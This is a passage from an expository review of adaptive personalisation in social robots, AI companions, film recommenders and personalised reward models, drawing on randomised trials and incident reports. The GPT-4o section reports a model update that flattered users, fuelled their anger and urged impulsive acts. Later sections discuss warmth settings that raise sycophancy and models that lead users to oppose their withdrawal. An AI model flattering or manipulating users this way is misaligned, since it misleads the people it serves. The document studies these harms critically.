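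The list of known words, or a better mix of books, might have been enough. A fairer comparison would give each child in a second group the stories that Tega had chosen for another child. Both groups would then hear equally varied stories, but only the first group's would be fitted to each child.

The signs of engagement are also ambiguous. Children in the personalised group leaned towards the robot more often, but they also leaned away more often, which could be fidgeting. Wrist sensors showed more arousal in these children even during the opening chat, before Tega had told a story. They may have been looking forward to the story after earlier sessions, or been more excitable to begin with.

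*Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) argues that adaptation is optional, partly because people readily see intention in a robot without sophisticated adaptation, and partly because a less adaptive robot raises fewer privacy concerns. It cites long-term work in which a robot without sophisticated adaptation became more comforting over time, and finds similar results with a robot that used a language model to respond more flexibly. The experiments were separate, so they don't show that the two robots work equally well, but they do put the burden of proof on those who favour the more complicated one.

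### Hints that outlast their usefulness

*Sequencing Matters*, a study of robots in autism therapy, separates personalisation, which deals with differences between people, from adaptation, which deals with changes in one person over time. A robot that remembers too much can personalise well but adapt badly.

Suppose a child begins each session by answering ten questions unaided. The robot uses the results to estimate what share of questions she will get wrong in the next session, and gives hints throughout that session if the estimate is at least 50%. For ten sessions she gets 80% wrong. Then she understands the method and gets 20% wrong, except in session 16, when she has slept badly. The table shows three ways of making the estimate.

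| After session | Wrong that day | Average of all sessions | Last session only | Recent sessions count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 11 | 20% | 75% | 20% | 62% |
| 12 | 20% | 70% | 20% | 49% |
| 15 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| 16 (bad day) | 80% | 61% | 80% | 45% |
| 17 | 20% | 59% | 20% | 38% |

The robot that averages everything keeps giving hints until session 23. With weekly sessions, that is about three months of help she doesn't need. The robot that uses only the last session stops giving hints at once, but after the bad day it gives them throughout session 17, when she is back to normal. The third robot moves its estimate 30% of the way towards each new result. It stops giving hints after two good sessions and doesn't start again after the bad day.

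But two bad days in a row would raise the third robot's estimate from 30% to 56% and bring the hints back. That would be right if she had forgotten the method, but not if she just had a cold. With someone who has dementia, a robot with a long memory would make the opposite mistake and go on withholding help after they had begun to need it. Whatever weight it uses, the robot can't distinguish an illness from a lasting decline without other evidence, such as a carer's remark that the person has been unwell.

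Tega's program had a version of the third rule. It averaged the first few observations of each score equally and then gave every new one a weight of at least an eighth. But that minimum matters only from about the eighth observation, and most scores had fewer, so the program mostly weighted observations equally. With a weight of one eighth, it would take six good sessions to stop the hints in the example above, almost as long as the whole trial.

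The hints can also make it hard to tell when the child no longer needs them, because a robot that helps before she has tried can't observe what she can do alone. Kiwi avoided this by waiting for a mistake before giving a hint.

### When the novelty goes

A new robot is exciting whatever it does, so a program that learns from engagement can attribute the effect of novelty to the robot's behaviour. Suppose a child plays for 20 minutes in the first week and two minutes less each week after that, regardless of the robot's manner. If the robot jokes for two weeks and is then quiet for two, she plays for an average of 19 minutes with the jokes and 15 without, and the program will wrongly rate joking as better. Because the decline is steady, joking in the first and fourth weeks and staying quiet in between would give an average of 17 minutes for each, correctly showing that the jokes make no difference.

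Tega's measure of facial expression had a related weakness. The program set the four bands from each child's own range during the first session, so that it wouldn't score a quiet child as bored. But the robot was also newest to the child in that session. If her expressions became milder as she got used to Tega, later stories would have earned less reward than earlier ones, even if she liked them just as much.

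Interest doesn't always fade. In the study by Clabaugh and colleagues, the seven children with usable video were engaged 65% of the time on average, with no upward or downward trend over the month. Children best suited to easier games were less engaged. The researchers suspect that these children had to sit through too many hard games before the program found their level. Another possible explanation is that children who are good at maths enjoy maths games more.

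Relying on facial expressions is riskier with some users than with others. *Personalized Behaviour Models* (2022), a survey of robots in autism therapy, warns that autistic children often have difficulty expressing emotions, so a robot that learns from its estimate of their feelings may learn the wrong behaviour.

### A robot that children liked, and what happened without it

Engagement can also be high without progress toward the family's main goal. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had already used Qrobot, a penguin-shaped desktop robot, for up to three months. They randomly assigned half the families to keep the robot for eight weeks and half to put it away. Thirty-seven children had usable results at the end.

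| Measure | Kept the robot: start → end | Put it away: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, rated by a parent or guardian (lower is better) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Wish for social contact, rated by a parent or guardian | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Empathy, rated by a parent or guardian | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Reading emotions from photographs of eyes (out of 28) | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |

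Children who kept the robot became less anxious and rated it very easy to use. Those who no longer had it improved more at dealing with people. One boy could answer the robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried. In another family, a girl who no longer had the robot fetched a blanket and covered her mother with it.

Parents knew which group they were in, and those who had put the robot away may have been looking for improvement. The eye test is less prone to this bias because the child takes it, and its results also favoured the group without the robot. Eleven families in that group also reported more shared activities, such as reading and outdoor play, so the benefit may have come from the extra time with parents. That could still be a reason for a family to put the robot away for a while. The children without the robot had also been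 diagnosed earlier, though adjusting for time since diagnosis hardly changed the results.

The trial tested whether having the robot helped, but it didn't test adaptation. The researchers could not modify Qrobot, a commercial product, and it kept no record of how long anyone used it. An adaptive version might have done better, but it might also have drawn the children further away from other people if it had learned to maximise playing time.

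An earlier home study had a more encouraging result. *A Systematic Review of Robotic Rehabilitation for Cognitive Training* reports that Scassellati and colleagues gave 12 autistic children a robot for half an hour a day for a month, and the children got better at sharing attention with adults even when the robot was absent. The robot adjusted the difficulty of its games, but the sessions also included a caregiver, which may have mattered more. Meng and colleagues similarly suggest that designers involve other people. The robot could set tasks that need a second person, end each game by sending the child to tell someone about it, or start a calming exercise and hand it over to a parent. They also suggest shortening the robot's sessions over time. They still want the robot to comfort children, since anxiety is a serious problem for many autistic children.

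None of these suggestions has been tested in a trial with Qrobot, and a robot that learns from engagement would work against the last one. Its program would count every shortened session as a failure unless the designers also rewarded it for what the child did with other people afterwards, which the robot mostly can't observe.

### When the user and the carer disagree

Tega gave engagement and learning equal weight, but the children and their teachers might have weighted them differently. Suppose one story scores 100 for engagement and 0 for learning, and another scores 25 and 50. With equal weights, the first story wins by 50 to 37.5. If engagement counted for less than 40% of the total, the second would win. More data about the child can make the four scores more accurate, but choosing the weights requires a judgement about how much her enjoyment should count relative to her vocabulary.

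*Co-STAR* (2026) describes the benefit of cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of structured mental activities for people with dementia, as roughly equal to a six-month delay in decline. People often don't keep up the home version. *Co-STAR* reports a one-week test of a robot that delivers the therapy at home by itself. A week is long enough to show whether the robot works in a home, but too short to track changes in memory or preferences.

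Many carers would welcome such a robot. In interviews for *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (2025), 13 participants thought a robot would help people with dementia do the activities more regularly than a caregiver would. One interviewee said that a robot won't "roll its eyes" when someone repeats himself, but also wanted the person with dementia to be able to opt in or out of its functions.

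An opt-out can cause disagreement once someone uses it. If a man refuses his exercises every afternoon, his daughter may want the robot to keep asking, because she is thinking of the next six months. The robot would soon stop asking if it learned only from his refusals, and would nag him if it learned only from her. A reasonable compromise is to let him refuse any session, let her decide how often the robot may offer one, and keep a record of his refusals that she can see.

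Carers can also choose the content, as they do in the system described in *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026). The paper observes that most robots personalise automatically, with little involvement from carers. A carer knows things that would take a robot months to learn, such as which songs the man she cares for used to dance to. But she may be choosing what he used to like. If he keeps turning the music off, he may have stopped liking it, or it may upset him because he can no longer remember where he knows it from. The robot should at least tell her that he keeps turning it off.

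## AI companions: whether pleasing users changes what they want

An *AI companion* is a conversational system that someone uses for company or emotional support. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, but many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, in which a third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. A carer may notice that a man keeps turning off his robot's music and ask him why, but someone talking to an AI companion usually has nobody watching. The company behind it therefore learns about her mostly from what she types, how often she returns and which replies she rates.

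A user can give a companion instructions, such as "don't lecture me", and the program can keep notes on earlier conversations. The program inserts both before each new conversation, which leaves the language model itself unchanged. Training does change the model. The company has it write replies, scores them with reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Instructions and notes affect one user, but training can pool many people's ratings and change the model for everyone. A companion may therefore remember the name of a user's sister from its notes, yet flatter the user in a way it learned from other people's ratings.

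### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began releasing an update to its model GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This excessive eagerness to please is usually called *sycophancy*.

OpenAI's update to ChatGPT combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement individually. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that they do so broadly.

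The weight given to each signal can change which reply training favours, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a user asks about her plan to leave her job. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, at 0.70 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.60. Training would then make flattery more likely in every conversation, even with people who would have preferred frankness.

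Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, which looked good, and gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well. A trial that measures whether people like a model is unlikely to detect sycophancy.

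OpenAI watched the response over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, a process that took about a day. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer a choice of personalities, since one default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It has since promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release.

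A thumbs-up is weak evidence of long-term satisfaction because people give it on the spot. A woman who asks for help with a furious email to her sister at eleven at night may be delighted by a reply that takes her side. If she regrets the email by the weekend, her thumbs-up stays on record. It may have been accurate when she gave it, but anyone who trains a model on it is assuming that it still holds. She also rated only the reply she saw, so nobody knows whether she would have liked a calmer one better.

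The April update shows that users' ratings changed a model, but it isn't evidence that the model changed what users wanted. They had it for only a few days, and OpenAI's accounts don't include any measurement of what they wanted before and after.

### A month with a warm or a cold system

Kirk and colleagues took such measurements in a randomised trial that varied how strongly a chat system sought a relationship with its user. A strongly relationship-seeking system jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and takes an interest in her. Telling a model to behave this way is unreliable because the user can tell it to stop. The researchers instead used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, as it processed text. They trained the vector on pairs of replies so that adding it made relationship-seeking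 replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. Multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 produced five versions of the system, ranging from cold and formal to effusive.

The 2,028 adults from the survey entered the trial, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Random assignment determined which version of the system each person used, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the system received summaries of their earlier conversations. They talked to the system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 reached the final session. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and most of them answered a follow-up survey after a month without the system.

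Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette she barely enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the system was. They measured wanting by asking people each week whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over, and at the end of the study how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future.

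The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by the system | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
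| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

Wanting and liking diverged slightly. Over the month, engagement scores fell by about 3 points for the warm versions and rose by slightly more than that for the cold ones, but the warm versions still scored higher at the end. Sadness rose roughly 3 points more with the warm versions between the first week and the last, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

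Most of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so people may have been reacting to the ending rather than growing more attached each week. Some may have been sorry to lose the work, which paid £12 an hour, although pay can't explain the difference between versions because everyone received it. Sadness also differs from dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), another randomised trial, describes a stricter measure that combines distress at separation with a feeling of needing the chatbot.

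Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which they read as a sign of dependency. About a quarter of people would show that pattern if the two trends were unrelated noise, so the percentage means little by itself. The comparison between versions is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when warmth was combined with personal conversations.

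### Did the system change what people wanted?

Answers to the question about future companionship give the clearest evidence of influence. Users were randomly assigned to warm versions, so the warmth caused the 5.8-point difference (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). A single session with a warm version made no significant difference a month later.

However, participants' ratings are self-reports rather than behaviour, and because the sessions were compulsory, the trial couldn't show whether people would have opened the app unprompted. The difference may also reflect learning. Someone who had never had a pleasant conversation with a machine might have discovered that she enjoyed them, which would change what she knew about such conversations more than what she valued.

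In the only test of behaviour, people could spend a little extra time at the end saying goodbye to the system, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. But they didn't differ significantly overall between warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models, and the typical 2025 release behaved like a model set to about 0.3.

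The steering vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In the team's tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. So people may have become attached partly because the system agreed with them. This makes the trial more relevant to the GPT-4o update, but harder to interpret.

Memory mattered little, although people noticed it. When asked whether the system remembered their earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. But memory didn't make the system more engaging or likeable, and it moved people's view of the system from tool towards friend by only 3 points, compared with 14 for warmth. Even without memory, people rated a warm version 13 points more personalised than a cold one, so a companion can evidently seem personalised without storing anything about its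 user.

What a company learns from its users depends on what it measures and when. If it compares versions in a single conversation, it will see the 11-point advantage and train for warmth, although most of that advantage disappears within a month. If it counts how often people return, it may mistake users wanting the companion more for users enjoying it more.

### Whether users were better off

Warm conversations briefly lifted people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones, and the lift shrank over the month. By the end, Kirk and colleagues found no difference between warm and cold versions in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average effect within four weeks. The results provide little evidence about people in crisis or about years of use.

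People who talked about personal matters ended with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who talked about policy. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved and the personal group had not changed, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm. But people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, which weakens that comparison.

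*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also found little effect on wellbeing. For three weeks, one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day while another played word games. Loneliness, social health and relationships with other people did not differ significantly between the groups, but the companion group reported a stronger desire to connect socially on days 7 and 14 (about 1.9 compared with 1.5). The chatbot may have encouraged people to seek company or left them feeling they lacked it.

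In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users for longer but without an experiment. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain so, and the users who were most engaged at the second survey reported less time with other people and lower wellbeing. The link was weak. A user whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average at the start would, through continued use, be about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing a year later.

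Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with other people mainly explains the link, but their estimates don't support "mainly". For intensity of use, less time with others accounts for 0.02 standard deviations, and 0.06 remains after allowing for it, although the remainder isn't statistically significant. They measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and then turned to a chatbot, rather than withdrawing because they used one.

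The same survey offers slight evidence of preference drift. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number who described the relationship as some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Heavier use at the start also predicted more use for companionship later, which is consistent with the idea that using chatbots makes people want them as companions. The results would also fit people who had always wanted a companion but only reported it a year later.

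Zhang and colleagues cite several other studies in which companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard, but note that most earlier work relied on one-off surveys, short experiments or users' recollections. A conversation can comfort someone tonight without making her less lonely next month, and the mood and wellbeing results in Kirk's trial fit that pattern.

### When OpenAI took GPT-4o away

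In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that software developers could still use it.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For that user, another model with the same name and memories would have been a different option. The user had come to value the companion being GPT-4o in itself, a preference nobody could have had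 before the model existed.

One user's history shows how such a preference can form. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* describes a woman, Rae, who started asking the model about diet and skincare after a divorce. She began talking to it daily, gave it a name and eventually held an online wedding with it. When OpenAI retired the model, she moved to a platform she had created to continue the relationship, and said the new version felt different.

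These reports can't show how common such attachments are. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English and using a protest hashtag, and Lai notes that people may exaggerate grief for an audience. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger collection, about 57,000 posts that could be classified by theme, but these also came from the protest movement. About 15% concerned people's experiences with the model, and 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

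OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. After the August protest, however, OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If the percentage covers everyone on ChatGPT, it includes many people who could not choose GPT-4o, and so understates the model's popularity among those who could.

The protests also do not prove that GPT-4o created the attachment. Rae might have found another confidant after her divorce. Some people may have missed a familiar tool, or resented losing a choice they had paid for. Lai found demands for rights in 52% of posts that described the change as forced or imposed, compared with 15% of other posts, though only 31 posts used such language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports a large difference between reactions in Japanese and English, so the model alone did not determine how people responded.

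People may also hide attachment in public. In July 2026, new Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect, and at least two large platforms removed the companions users had built. 凤凰网's feature *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) describes people exporting chat records of more than a million characters to rebuild their partners at home. Others refused to try because they thought the copy would not be the same. Yet campaigners insisted they were not emotionally dependent and were defending their digital intellectual property.

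### A preference to respect, or a product of the system

Some users and their supporters hold that a company should treat attachment like any other strong preference. They can point to Ursie Hart, who told reporters that a companion had helped her with daily routines while she was struggling with ADHD, and who collected testimonies from hundreds of others. Kirk's trial also offers some support, since a month with a warm system did no measurable harm on average. In the same trial, 45% of people came to like the system more as they came to want it more, as happens at the start of many good friendships. Friends also change what we want, and few people would distrust a preference for an old friend's company because the friend produced it.

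Users' attachment to an AI companion is hard to take at face value because, unlike a friend, the companion has a personality adjusted according to ratings from millions of strangers, and its maker loses a subscriber if the relationship ends. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that lasting relationships with AI pose a new problem beyond keeping systems safe and under control. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If that happens, their protests partly reflect the company's own influence on them, which makes the protests weaker evidence for keeping the model. Several lawsuits, some alleging wrongful death, also name GPT-4o, although Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* reported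 in February 2026 that they were still in progress.

The randomised evidence suggests that the product partly creates the attachment, because people assigned a warmer system ended up wanting more AI companionship. The effect was modest, and helping to create an attachment doesn't entitle a company to ignore it. Rae's loss is the same whether or not the model shaped her wish to keep it. When a company withdraws a model, it can take that loss seriously, for example by giving notice and running the old and new versions side by side for a time, as *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends, without treating the attachment as a reason to make the next model more endearing.

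OpenAI responded to the protests by letting users choose. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that they could now select a friendly style and adjust the model's warmth. This respects differences between people better than a single default does. But Kirk's results suggest that a user may want something different after a month with a warm setting than she would after a month with a cold one, so the initial setting could influence which one she later chooses.

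## Recommenders and text assistants: following taste over time

A film service may hold years of one person's ratings, each with a date. Her ratings from five years ago could reflect tastes she no longer has, but they may also be most of the data the service has about her. A text assistant that learns from its user's past choices has the same problem. Two studies, one of film ratings and one of language models, seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether old choices should count for less.

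### Generosity and taste

Netflix released more than 100 million dated ratings for a contest to improve its predictions by 10%. About 480,000 customers had rated 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005, averaging 208 films each. According to *Communications of the ACM*, other researchers had noticed patterns over time in these ratings but struggled to use them. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) describes methods that used these patterns and later played a central part in the winning entry.

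Koren starts with a prediction that ignores what kinds of film the viewer likes. Suppose the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets half a star more than average, and Joe, a harsh critic, gives 0.3 stars less than other people. The prediction for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. Because Joe's harshness can change, Koren replaces the fixed 0.3 with a sum that depends on the date:

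generosity on day t = usual level + gradual drift + shift on that day only

The drift is proportional to the number of days from Joe's average rating date raised to the power 0.4, so it grows more and more slowly. If Joe's coefficient is −0.02, his ratings 400 days after that date will have fallen by 0.02 × 400^0.4 ≈ 0.22 stars, and the prediction for *Titanic* drops to about 3.7. The last term accounts for the way a person's ratings on a single day tended to cluster around one value. Joe may have been in a good mood, his first rating may have influenced the next, or his sister may have been using the account.

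| What the model allows to change over time | Error in stars |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Each film's popularity | 0.9771 |
| Popularity, and gradual drift in each user's generosity | 0.9731 |
| All of these, and single-day shifts in generosity | 0.9605 |

The error is the root mean square, a kind of average that gives large mistakes extra weight. Every user's test ratings came later than the ratings used for training.

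Single-day shifts account for about two thirds of the improvement in the table, although Joe's mood next month can't be predicted and the model sets the shift to zero for future dates. A later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* explains that the term helps by removing noise from past ratings, so that the model doesn't treat one good-humoured evening as a lasting tendency to rate generously.

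A user's ratings can gradually drift up or down without any change in preference. A user who starts to rate every film a quarter of a star lower still ranks the films in the same order. In early 2004 the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6, and one possible explanation Koren gives is that Netflix had changed the labels attached to the stars. A program that used ratings as a direct measure of enjoyment would treat the jump as a sudden increase in how much customers enjoyed films.

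To follow Joe's tastes, the full model adds another term:

predicted rating = average + film's popularity + Joe's generosity + (film's features × Joe's tastes)

The program learns the features from the pattern of ratings. Some resemble recognisable qualities, such as the amount of action, and others have no obvious meaning. Joe's taste for each feature can drift over time or shift for a day, as his generosity can. In preference drift, for example, his taste for psychological thrillers might fall from 0.9 to 0.2 while his taste for crime dramas rises from 0.2 to 0.9. A film that scores 1 for thriller and 0 for crime would then lose 0.7 stars, a film with the reverse scores would gain 0.7, and the two might change places in his ranking.

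With 200 features, letting popularity, generosity and taste all vary with time reduced the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799. A time-varying model with 20 features also beat the fixed model with 200. But because all three changes were introduced together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from following taste. Koren describes changes in taste as the hardest to capture, because the evidence for them is spread over many features.

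### Whether to forget old ratings

Koren also tried giving older ratings less weight during training, at several rates of decay. Predictions improved as the decay slowed and were best with no decay. People's tastes changed, but many of their old preferences persisted, and each user had too few ratings to discount the older ones.

The program can also learn about the films from old ratings. If many people liked the same two films within a few weeks of each other in 2001, those films probably have something in common, and the program can still use that in 2005 to recommend one of them to somebody else.

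The finding concerns how much each rating counts in training. Koren's second model, which predicts a rating from the same user's ratings of related films, does let old ratings lose influence over a new prediction, at a rate learned for each user. At a rate of 0.001 a day, a rating from a year earlier has 69% of the influence of a fresh one, and a rating from five years earlier has 16%. But training still gives all past ratings equal weight. The model can therefore recommend a film based mainly on what Joe has liked recently, while using his whole history to learn which films are related. This and the other time effects reduced the second model's error from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

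*Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) tested the value of old ratings more directly, on another collection. The researchers removed 15 ratings from each user's training record (the first 15, the last 15 or a random 15) and then predicted the user's final rating. Accuracy generally fell, and the size of the drop depended on which ratings they removed. Early ratings can therefore be worth keeping, but the test doesn't show how much weight to give them.

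### A few weights for each new user

Film services can compare people who have rated the same films, but a text assistant writes new replies all the time. Companies usually pool many raters' comparisons of replies into one reward model. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, split the reward model into a part that everyone shares and a short list of weights for each person. The score is still a weighted sum:

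r = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wd·fd

The program learns the features, f1 to fd, from many people's comparisons. Each comparison includes an anonymous code for the rater, which links the choices made by the same person. Nobody has to explain those choices or name the features. For a new user, the program keeps the features fixed and learns only her weights, by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to her comparisons.

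Suppose the program has learned two features, one that tracks detail and one that tracks informality. Mia's weights are 3 for detail and 1 for informality, and Tom's are 1 and 3. Mia and Tom see the same two explanations of compound interest.

| | Detail | Informality | Mia's score | Tom's score | Score with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Reply B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

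With a gap of 1.2, Mia has a 77% chance of choosing reply A and Tom has a 23% chance. A shared model that uses the average of their weights scores the replies equally, so it can't predict which one either of them would choose.

If a third user chooses reply A, she probably gives detail more weight than informality, because A scores 0.6 higher on detail and 0.6 lower on informality. She might still dislike both, but dislike detail less. Her choice between two replies that differed only in detail would show whether she likes it.

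Barreto and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with alternative replies, using about 61,000 examples for training and 985 for testing. They simulated users who each liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as a reply's length or number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible users. The program had no access to these properties and had to learn its own features, 32 of them in the main comparison.

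With ten answers from each of 500 new users, the program predicted about 70% of their choices on new examples. Even with perfect questions and error-free answers, ten answers could only have narrowed the 8,192 possible users to about eight. The program adapted well with 30 answers, and more answers helped only slightly.

How much more accurate a personal reward model is than a shared one depends on how much people disagree. If users are equally likely to like or dislike each property, every possible user has an exact opposite. A shared model that is right about one of them is wrong about the other, so its average accuracy can't exceed 50%. A personal model with 70% accuracy in that population would be a gain of 20 percentage points. When people mostly agree, the gain shrinks, and Barreto and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests that a personal model may then need more data than a shared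 one to be as accurate.

Labelling each choice with the person who made it also matters while the program is learning the features. When the researchers fitted only the last layer of an ordinary shared model to each new user's ten answers, the model did no better than before, apparently because its features had averaged out the differences between people.

For a more realistic test, the researchers replaced the simulated users with existing reward models trained on human choices, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for a second dataset, PersonalLLM. Each served in turn as the new user and supplied 50 answers. The method matched or beat the shared model in most cases. But the researchers kept only examples on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, which favours personalisation.

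Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals, because each of those reward models already averages many people's tastes. But real people are also less consistent. The simulated users always chose the higher-scoring reply, whereas people who judged the same text replies twice repeated only 68% of their choices. Ten answers from a person could therefore reveal much less than ten from a simulated user.

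### Discounting old comparisons

Barreto's method gives each person one fixed set of weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, deal with change by making recent comparisons count for more. They adapted direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. Ordinary training adds up a penalty for each comparison that the model predicts badly. Son and colleagues multiply each penalty by a discount:

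total penalty = sum of γ^age × −log P(the reply the person chose)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and P comes from a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which the scores may change over time. With a discount of 0.9 per day, an answer counts about 48% as much as one given a week later (0.9 to the seventh power). A home robot that moves its estimate 30% of the way towards each new result follows the same rule, with a discount of 0.7 per session.

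Suppose an assistant asks Mia every day whether she prefers a long or a short reply. For 60 days she chooses the long one 90% of the time, and then she starts choosing it only 30% of the time. If the program counts all her answers equally, it will take about 120 more days to detect that she now prefers short replies. With a discount of 0.9, it will take 11 days.

But the discount also makes the program's estimate less reliable when a preference hasn't changed. If Mia answers once a day for a year, the discounted record is about as informative as 19 equally weighted answers. If she has a steady 60% preference for long replies, the estimate will typically be off by 11 percentage points, compared with less than 3 without the discount. On roughly one day in five, it will wrongly favour short replies.

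The formula discounts answers by age, whether or not anything has contradicted them, so it works worst for preferences that seldom come up. If a user rejects a recipe with shellfish, that answer will have 0.2% of its original weight after 60 days, even if she is allergic to shellfish and hasn't asked for another seafood recipe since.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open language model, using three datasets in which they created the drift themselves:

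- In UltraFeedback, one reward model labelled the examples up to step 50, 65 or 80 of 100, and another labelled the rest.
- In a set of survey questions on global issues, opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil.
- In a set of conversations about harmful requests, the labels switched from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, either suddenly or gradually.

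The discounted version predicted the latest preferences up to 20 percentage points better than ordinary training when the change was recent and affected most of the examples. On the survey questions it scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. When preferences did not change, the two methods performed equally well.

In these tests, the researchers knew how much drift they had created. For the conversations about harmful requests, they calculated the discount from the step at which the change occurred, and their formula gives about 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A real assistant wouldn't know when the change occurs. The theoretical analysis has the same problem, because its recommended discount depends on a limit on the total drift, which it assumes the designer knows.

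The results look like a contradiction of Koren's, but the two studies had very different data.

| | Koren | Son and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes | Each of 480,000 people, at different times and in different directions | A single simulated source of preferences |
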